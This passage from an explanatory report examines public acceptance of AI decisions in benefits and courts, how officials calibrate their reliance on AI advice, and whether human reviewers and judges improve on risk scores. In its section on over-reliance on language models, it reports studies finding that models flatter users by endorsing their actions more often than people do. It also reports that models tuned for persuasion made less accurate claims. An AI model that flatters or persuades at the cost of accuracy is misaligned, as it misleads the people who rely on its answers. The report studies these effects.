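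About 20 percent of the American participants were receiving benefits, in line with the population. In one of the British surveys, half the participants received Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households. Many people would accept slightly more errors in return for a shorter wait, but claimants rejected the AI significantly more often than other participants did. Many British participants preferred human caseworkers even if the AI was equally fast and accurate.

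Claimants have more to lose from an error than taxpayers who never claim. A wrongful refusal can cost a claimant her rent money, while the other taxpayers may notice only that the service has become cheaper. If an agency surveyed 200 claimants and 800 other people, it might find that 40 percent of the claimants and 70 percent of the others accepted the AI. It could then report 64 percent support overall, even though most claimants did not accept the system.

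The researchers also asked benefit claimants and non-claimants to predict each other's answers. Non-claimants overestimated how far claimants would trust the AI, even when offered a bonus for accuracy. Claimants predicted non-claimants' views more accurately. Officials who have never claimed benefits may also overestimate claimants' trust, so agencies need to ask claimants directly.

Telling participants that they could appeal to a human administrator increased trust only slightly. In a British experiment by Horvath and colleagues, which Pickering and colleagues summarise, people were more supportive of AI-based public services that had high accuracy, transparency and an accessible appeals process. The two results are compatible, because the option to appeal may make one AI service more attractive than another without making either as attractive as a caseworker. Claimants may also doubt that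 an appeal would work, and Robodebt's victims had good reason to.

### The same decision from a machine

Surveys of this kind do not show whether people object to the decision or to the machine making it. Experimenters can test this by describing the same decision to everyone and randomly varying who makes it. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) did this with 2,100 people in Hungary, using hypothetical decisions about medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. Participants trusted the decisions more when a human was involved, except in financial investment. The effect was weaker among people who understood AI well and among those with few worries about privacy.

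The exception fits Min Kyung Lee's earlier experiment on management (2018). Her participants considered work assignments and schedules equally fair whether a manager or an algorithm made them. They judged algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating employees' work, tasks they associated with human skills. People may see an investment as a calculation too, but the Hungarian experiment did not establish that this was their reason.

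Changing the procedure can also close the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human decision-makers. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that laypeople considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, all else being equal. The gap narrowed if the AI judge held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision, and in some versions participants considered the AI no less fair than a human. They preferred human judges more because they expected accurate and thorough decisions than because of qualities only a person could have. If that is right, evidence of better performance could change many people's minds. The claimants in the Max Planck surveys are harder to persuade, since many preferred a caseworker who was no more accurate than the AI.

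Theo Araujo and colleagues reported in 2020 that people in the Netherlands worried about automated decisions in general, yet often rated specific AI decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. A poll about "AI in the courts" may therefore find more opposition than a poll that describes one particular use.

People can also judge a machine too favourably. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated in hiring than when a person did, because they were less inclined to think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. But the rejected applicant loses the job either way, and an employer could face fewer complaints after switching to an algorithm that discriminates just as much as its recruiters did.

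### Acceptance and deserved trust

Some questions about AI decisions depend on what people value, so opinion is the right kind of evidence for them. One example is how many extra weeks of waiting for benefits are worth one fewer wrongful refusal. Tests of the system cannot settle this, and claimants know best what a delay or a refusal does to them. Surveys can also identify which protections people want most. In the Rutgers survey, 76 percent wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6 percent disagreed.

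Neither support nor opposition shows whether a system deserves trust. In the Rutgers survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. Both groups were judging the same technology, so a change in its trustworthiness cannot by itself explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions. By the causal test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, at least some of that confidence was unwarranted.

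Using AI often does not seem to make people much better judges of it. When Rutgers asked participants to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48 percent right on average. Daily users got 49 percent right, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics. Personal experience would be a weak guide even for a well-informed user. A claimant who gets a correct decision cannot tell whether the system wrongly refused someone else. Even a large group of satisfied claimants could not tell unless someone compared their files with those of the people it refused.

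## Calibrated reliance and how well people achieve it

The people affected by a decision usually see only the result, but the official or arbitrator who works with an AI system has to choose whether to act on its output. Calibrated reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance.

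In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) described the same two failures in people's use of automation of all kinds: misuse, in which people rely on it inappropriately, and disuse, in which people reject what it can do. They also distinguished three ways in which trust can fit a system well or badly. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capabilities. Resolution is how much trust changes when those capabilities change. An official's trust has low resolution if it hardly changes when a system's error rate falls from 20 percent to 2 percent. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part or function of the system, and to a particular time.

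A person's trust in a system can match its average accuracy but be wrong for each type of case. Suppose a system decides 95 percent of simple claims correctly but only 60 percent of claims from self-employed people, and the agency receives equal numbers of each. An official who expects it to be right about 78 percent of the time is correct on average, but she will trust it too little on simple claims and too much on claims from self-employed people.

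Lee and See wrote about trust, and people's stated trust can differ from their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' stated reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. An agency therefore has to observe its officials making decisions to find out whether they catch errors.

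### Two rates and a stricter test

Researchers usually measure calibrated reliance by the share of correct AI outputs a person accepts and the share of incorrect ones they reject. Both measures are necessary because someone who accepts everything scores 100 percent on correct outputs and zero on incorrect ones.

The rate at which people agree with an AI cannot replace them. Suppose three officials decide the same 100 yes-or-no claims with a system that is right on 80 of them:

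| | Official A | Official B | Official C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Right outputs accepted | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 100 | 68 | 60 |

All three agree with the system equally often, but A catches every error and C catches none. Final accuracy is more informative than agreement but can also mislead, because an official who accepted every output would get 80 claims right, more than B or C, without catching any errors.

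Even the two rates have a flaw. An official may accept a right output only because she had already reached the same answer, in which case the AI had no influence on her. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

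- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

These ratios can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose an official working alone would get 70 of 100 claims right, and the AI gets 80 right. Both are right on 60 claims and both are wrong on 10, so the AI could correct her on 20 and mislead her on 10. She accepts the correction on 5 of the 20 and keeps her right answer on 9 of the 10.

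| | Usual rate | Stricter ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Right output | Accepts 65 of 80 (81%) | Switches on 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Wrong output | Rejects 9 of 20 (45%) | Keeps her answer on 9 of 10 (90%) |

By the usual rates, she seems too ready to accept the AI's errors, so a manager might train her to be more sceptical. By the stricter ratios, the AI seldom misleads her, but she also seldom lets it correct her. She makes 74 correct decisions, fewer than the AI would have made alone, and more scepticism would probably lower that number.

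The stricter test also has a gap, because it ignores the 10 claims on which both the official and the AI were wrong. Those claimants suffer the same harm whether or not the AI influenced the official. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the traditional measure, ten used the one from Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third that also counts cases in which the AI confirms a person's first answer. This variety makes it hard to compare results across experiments.

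Even careful people cannot always reach 100 percent on both rates. Schemmer and colleagues point out that some errors are random and leave no sign that would help a person identify them. If all of an AI's errors were like this, an official who was right less often than the AI would do best to accept all of its output. Her rate of rejecting wrong output would then be zero because she couldn't identify the errors, not because she was careless.

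### Aversion and appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described a costly form of under-reliance in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In some of their experiments, participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's practice forecasts and how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of the model's forecasts or their own. In the first experiment, about a quarter of those who had seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with about two-thirds of those who had not.

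The model was more accurate than the participants, but they avoided it even after watching it outperform a human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate as advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from people.

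Differences in design help reconcile the two sets of experiments. Dietvorst's participants became averse to the algorithm after seeing it make errors, which Logg's participants had not seen. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, as Dietvorst's participants often did. National security experts gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

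In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveys economic experiments, mainly from 2020 to 2026, and finds no general tendency to avoid algorithms or to defer to them. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may be a dislike of giving up control to anyone. In work by Ivanova-Stenzel, participants underused human agents as well as AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. Other experiments found less aversion under time pressure, when participants were less sure of their own forecasts. In one study, experienced workers were more averse than others because they felt more accountable for accepting bad advice. Such aversion can be reasonable for an official who will take the blame for an error she could not have detected.

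Neither tendency shows whether people's reliance is calibrated. Giving an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 may be far too much or far too little, depending on how good the algorithm is. If an employer overcame its recruiters' aversion to algorithms, the recruiters would accept more correct outputs, and perhaps more incorrect ones.

### When a pair does worse than one of its members

An official and an AI system working together could in principle beat either working alone, because each might catch the other's mistakes. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone examined how often this happens in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed each difference in performance in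 standard deviations:

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |

AI usually helped people, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. How well they did together depended heavily on which one was better. A person who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at recognising its mistakes, so she can use its good advice and ignore the rest. When the AI is better, she overrules more of its right answers than its wrong ones, as with the official who made 74 correct decisions with the help of a system that would have made 80 alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise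 report that people often cannot tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

People may also misjudge their own abilities. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which a person and an AI working together could outperform the AI alone if the AI chose which cases to pass to the person. The pair did worse when the person chose which cases to pass to the AI, because people could not identify the cases they found difficult.

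The meta-analysis undermines the common assumption that adding a person to a more accurate system can only improve its decisions. But the negative average does not mean that institutions should remove people whenever an AI scores higher. An agency that is not allowed to let software decide alone has to compare an official using AI with an official working without it, and the average gain in that comparison was substantial. Most of the experiments also predate the language models that agencies now use.

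### Why people over-rely on language models

A risk score is just a number, but a language model answers in sentences, and features of those sentences can persuade a reader without being evidence that the answer is right.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that readers tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their facts or logic. An official may therefore check a three-paragraph refusal less closely than a one-line refusal with the same mistake.

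Confident wording has a similar effect. When Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the model's explanations to express more doubt where its internal probabilities were lower, people became better at telling which answers were right. The internal probabilities contained useful information about the model's errors that its ordinary wording did not convey.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

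An official could make the same mistake by telling a model that she suspects a claimant of hiding income and asking whether the file supports her suspicion. If the model agrees because she suggested it, she may mistake its answer for independent confirmation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. The test from Schemmer and colleagues would not detect this kind of over-reliance, because it excludes cases where the person and the AI already agree.

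Developers can also make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Additional training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce the accuracy of the models' claims. The experiments measured changes in political opinion, so they are only indirect evidence about officials reading case files. But they show that the persuasiveness of a model's argument is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

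Some over-reliance has causes other than wording. Irlenbusch reports an experiment by Chevrier and colleagues in which participants followed deficient advice more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, and earned less as a result. In another experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, people followed AI advice that contradicted information they already had. Telling people that advice comes from an AI is not a reliable safeguard. Leib and colleagues found that participants followed AI advice encouraging dishonesty to a similar extent whether or not they knew its source.

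### What the remedies achieve and cost

A remedy that makes people more sceptical may lead them to reject more right output as well as more wrong output, and one that makes them more trusting may lead them to accept more of both. Researchers who claim that a remedy "improves reliance" therefore need to report separate figures for right and wrong output.

Explaining the AI's advice is the most popular remedy for poorly calibrated reliance, but it is one of the least effective. A meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that adding explanations to AI advice made no significant difference to people's performance. Schemmer and colleagues compared five earlier studies and found that some kinds of explanation helped people rely on the AI appropriately, while others had no effect or made their reliance worse.

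*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations slightly raised the overall share of appropriate decisions, by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and 3.8 when it broke the recommendation into parts. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If explanations only make people follow advice more often, they will raise accuracy when the AI is usually right and lower it when the AI is usually wrong.

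Some explanations involve a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants switched to correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed the important features. But participants who saw examples kept their own correct answers less often than those who got no explanation, by between 1.0 and 24.6 percent. That range is too wide to establish how serious the drawback was.

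These results may arise partly because the same model explains both its right and wrong answers, so the explanations look alike. An explanation helps most when a person can check it faster than she could redo the task, as when a model cites the page of a tenancy agreement that states the rent. Claimants are still entitled to reasons for a refusal, but an agency should not count those reasons as protection against error.

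Confidence scores can help much more if they are accurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right half the time. On puzzles where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. Where the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

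Misleading labels caused both kinds of error. Participants accepted wrong answers labelled high-confidence. They also rejected right answers labelled low-confidence more often than they accepted them. They kept following the labels even though, over the whole session, the high and low labels matched whether the answer was right on only 8 of 15 puzzles, about as often as chance would. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the result.

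Expressing uncertainty in words can have some of the same effects as labels. Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 that people answering medical questions agreed less with a language model, and were more accurate, when its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". An agency that wants this benefit first has to check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy on the agency's own cases. If the model assigns 90 percent confidence to each of 500 decisions, about 450 of them should be right. The agency has to repeat the check whenever the model or the mix of cases changes.

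Feedback shows people how often a system has been right compared with the alternatives. Irlenbusch considers feedback and incentives more effective than one-off disclosures or technical explanations. In forecasting experiments by Filiz and colleagues, participants became less averse to an algorithm as they learned how its performance compared with their own. Dargnies and colleagues found that managers delegated more hiring decisions to a better algorithm after seeing their own errors. Explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants did not increase their acceptance of it.

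This partly conflicts with Dietvorst's experiments, in which watching a superior model made people less willing to use it. Repeated comparisons over a longer period may explain the difference. A study by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that feedback also rarely removes the wish for control. A more basic weakness is that feedback can help an official judge whether to rely on the system in general, but not whether it has made a mistake on the claim in front of her. Feedback for each type of claim would be a better guide to individual claims.

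Small samples can mislead people too. Suppose an AI is right on 80 percent of claims and an official on 70 percent, and each decides 20 different claims. The official will get at least as many right as the AI about 30 percent of the time, by chance. Many public decisions also provide no prompt feedback. An agency may learn that it wrongly refused someone only if she appeals, so its records can make both the AI and the officials look more accurate than they are.

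There is better evidence for making people commit to an answer before they see an AI's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and related methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose replacement ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In different versions, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefits were greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

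Committing first also takes time. If it adds five minutes to each of 12,000 claims, an agency needs another 1,000 hours of staff time. Officials under pressure may enter a hasty first answer just to see the AI's recommendation, and the extra step would then take time without helping. The method also does not eliminate over-reliance. Everyone in the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues answered first, and confident wrong advice still misled them.

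Raees and Papangelis list this kind of method, which they call cognitive forcing, among the few that improved reliance, along with second opinions and explanations in the form of logical deductions. Most other explanations had no effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty in the one study they list that tested it. Twenty of the 22 studies they reviewed asked people to answer both before and after seeing the advice, as the stricter test requires. If answering first reduces over-reliance, these experiments probably underestimate it in offices where officials read the AI's recommendation first.

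### Decisions without a known answer

All these measures require somebody to know which outputs were right. That is possible for logic puzzles, but many public decisions have no right answer. In the housing example, an AI might recommend Chloe's family because they would benefit most in total. An official who instead gives the flat to Amira, who sleeps in her car, has not necessarily rejected a right output, because she may have given more weight to need.

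Benk and Sokol (2026) make a general version of this objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They distinguish small-world problems, in which people know the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, in which some of these are unknown or the goal itself is unclear. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter as a storm approaches. The AI answers correctly, but the shorter path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. This would count as a success in a test of calibrated reliance, because the hiker relied on a correct answer. But the test would not show that path length was the wrong thing to ask about, or that waiting might have been better than taking either path.

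Benk and Sokol argue that following advice is only one way of handling uncertainty. People can also adopt a rule or take small, reversible steps. When researchers ask only whether people accept or reject an output, they treat the goal and the options as settled. In Benk and Sokol's view, this discourages the design of systems that would help people work out what they want and which strategy suits the problem, as the person and the AI adjust to each other.

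Benk and Sokol anticipate the reply that better mathematics could solve the problem. Guo and colleagues, for example, define reliance using statistical decision theory and compare people with an ideal decision-maker. Benk and Sokol answer that this requires known values for every outcome, which large-world problems lack. They concede that judging a decision by its process can seem absurd after a bad result, and that measures of trust are useful for well-defined problems.

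The objection is sound for choices between values, but most public decisions also involve factual questions. An agency can check whether Amira has waited one year or six, and whether a model's summary of her file leaves out a medical letter. It can test whether its officials rely on the model appropriately for such questions, and leave the choice between need and waiting time to the council. The danger is that it will report the test results as if they covered the whole decision.

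Benk and Sokol's alternative has its own risk. They observe that an AI can alter a person's beliefs, preferences and goals, which makes it hard to choose a standard for judging its advice. This influence would be greater in a system that helps officials define the problem. An official can reject a recommendation, but she may not notice that a model has steered her towards one question and away from another, especially if it flatters her.

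People also sometimes reject correct AI output on principle. Irlenbusch cites work by Hannon and colleagues in which resistance to AI may express a concern for human agency or dignity. For example, a probation officer may know that an AI system's score is accurate and still refuse to let it influence whether someone returns to prison. Experimenters would record her refusal as under-reliance, even though she has not misjudged the system.

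The experiments also differ greatly from work in public offices. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most covered a single session, so they could not show whether people become more or less careful over months of use. Officials and judges have more training and more at stake, so field studies of their behaviour are better evidence of how they will use AI advice.

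Even in legal work, where correct answers exist, much of the evidence needed for calibrated reliance is missing. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses New York's rules for lawyers and courts, which call for understanding the limits of AI tools and reviewing their output carefully. Following these rules requires knowing how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Existing studies cover only how often particular tools fail. One study that Williams cites found that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries.

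Williams also distinguishes errors that appear in a document from errors of omission. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but she would have to repeat the research to find a binding precedent that the model left out, because nothing in the draft ruling would reveal it. A court or agency that wants to learn how often its staff miss such omissions would need independent experts to work through a random sample of files from the beginning, without seeing the AI's draft.

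## Human review of AI decisions

Many institutions have a person approve each AI decision to guard against errors. This makes the decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

### When review improves accuracy

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, and is right with probability a. A reviewer checks every answer. She rejects wrong answers at rate w and right answers at rate r. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting one means giving the other. The correct decisions after her review are the right answers she left alone, a(1 − r), and the wrong answers she reversed, (1 − a)w:

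Final accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

Review helps only if this is greater than a, so (1 − a)w has to exceed ar. Rearranging gives the condition:

w/r > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the system gives for every wrong one. If the system is right nine times in ten, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The last column below applies the formula to a reviewer who rejects 30 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones.

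| Accuracy of the AI alone | w/r must exceed | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 75.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 91.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.4% |

This reviewer is six times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, so she improves decisions when the system is right less than about 86 percent of the time and makes them worse when it is right more often. The official described earlier, who turned 80 correct outputs into 74 correct decisions, rejected 45 percent of wrong outputs and 19 percent of right ones. To improve on the system's outputs, she needed to be more than 4 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one, but she was only about 2.4 times as likely.

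If an AI system is 99 percent accurate, a reviewer who catches 30 percent of its errors raises accuracy only if she rejects fewer than one in 330 of its right answers. If she rejects 2 percent of its right answers, she lowers accuracy even if she catches every error.

### Costs, private information and doubtful cases

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 900 of them correctly. The reviewer in the table would reverse 30 of the wrongful refusals and 45 of the correct ones. The review would add 15 mistakes overall, but an agency should still want it if it considers a wrongful refusal more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment.

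The formula also treats w and r as fixed, but they depend on what the reviewer knows. An official who sees only the file the system used can find an error only by interpreting the same facts better than the system did. If she calls the claimant and learns that he was in hospital, she can reverse a refusal that looked sound on paper. Extra information of this kind can also mislead her, for example if the claimant sounds evasive because he is nervous.

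Finally, a reviewer doesn't have to check every case. Suppose a system is right on 900 of 1,000 claims, but on only 60 of the 100 it marks as doubtful. If the reviewer in the table checks all 1,000, the number of correct decisions falls to 885. If she checks only the doubtful ones, it rises to 909. She would also have ten times as long for each file, which might improve her rates. This works only if the marks are a good guide to the system's errors, because nobody will check the errors in unmarked claims.

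### Judges who override risk scores

Field studies rarely measure w and r directly, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. These studies can show how often judges override a score, for which defendants, and with what results.

In Kentucky, bail judges often rejected lenient recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the risk tool's recommendations, but it rose by only 4. The recommendations still influenced some decisions. The economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even though the predictions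 of risk had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake, since the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson told the outlet that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Defendants with the same score can differ in ways the score doesn't measure, so the gap may not be entirely due to race. But the overrides made bail less equal than following the recommendations would have.

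Virginia's courts began using a risk tool in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off for a diversion recommendation with those just above it. The two groups were nearly identical in risk, but those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges were therefore paying attention to the tool, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

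Some of the overrides reflected a different aim rather than a mistake. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young offenders high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had fully complied with the tool, it would have risen by 15 points. Researchers who measured only reoffending would count this leniency as error. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

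Judges also used their discretion more leniently for white defendants with high scores than for Black defendants with the same scores, and Black defendants had higher scores on average. The tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to it.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain. As noted earlier, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

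A judge may override an algorithm only because she wants to release more people, which doesn't show how skilled she is. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They counted missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct. They used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the missing outcomes, as in the New York bail study described earlier.

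The judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rate, an increase of 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than chance in choosing when to override the algorithm. The best 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar records, so their results probably differed because of how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release.

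These judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so the results may not apply to judges who question defendants at length. Research in other fields has also given mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires, and another in which algorithmic predictions helped radiologists only when they also had contextual information about the patient.

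### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

The Public Safety Assessment is a bail tool that dozens of US jurisdictions use. It scores defendants on their age and criminal history, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report what they believe was the first randomised trial of such a tool with real judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the assessment if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. In preliminary data on 1,891 cases, giving the judge the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or the defendants' later behaviour. Tentative evidence suggested that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

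*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the assessment, and the assessment alone. The judge's decisions differed from the assessment's recommendation in 30 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 24 percent when the judge had, but seeing it did not improve accuracy. The assessment alone would have required cash bail from more people who would not have offended, and was less accurate than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge, but that result is for a model available in 2024.

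The Wisconsin results seem to contradict those of Angelova and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 40 of 100 defendants and a judge detains 20. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method would count every harmless person among the 40 against the tool. Angelova and colleagues would compare the judge's 20 with the 20 defendants the tool rated riskiest. A tool can therefore rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse recommendations because its cut-off is too harsh. In that case, fixing the cut-off might achieve more than adding a reviewer.

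The Dane County judge also had more information. A police affidavit described each arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. Private information like this can make overrides accurate.

In Utah, the same tool was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a live hearing. Judges set cash bail although the tool recommended release in 52.7 percent of all cases when they did not see the recommendation, and in 46.1 percent when they did. Even when they saw the tool's recommendations to release, they overrode about 72 percent of them.

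Whether the tool improved Utah's decisions depends on how one weighs the consequences. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts only what a defendant will do without bail. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail, some would offend regardless, and in some cases bail would prevent a crime or provoke one. Two people with the same score may belong to different groups. The more weight the researchers gave to the harm of imposing cash bail, the more often their analysis favoured giving judges the tool. Under other weights, they could not tell from the data which arrangement was better.

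### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

A technical fault at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline once caused the system to show some call workers wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that these experienced staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

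The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they had evidence that did not depend on the faulty calculation. If the fault had corrupted the records instead, the workers might have been misled too. The finding is therefore good evidence that reviewers can catch a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a score that is working. The county's workers did, however, produce a smaller racial gap in investigations than the score alone would have.

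These field studies concern scores, which a worker can compare with her own impression of a case. An official reviewing a language model's draft refusal, or an arbitrator revising an AI-written award, starts from a finished argument that may leave out the evidence against it. Reviewers who can catch errors in scores may therefore miss errors in drafts.

### Who takes the blame

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People often cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and the policies make faulty systems look acceptable by creating a false sense of security. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause.

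Suppose an agency has an official review 200 benefit refusals a day, all drafted by an AI system, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. The agency can tell the public that a person approved every refusal. If a wrong refusal leaves a family without rent money, the agency can blame the official for missing the error, even though it chose the system and set the workload. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

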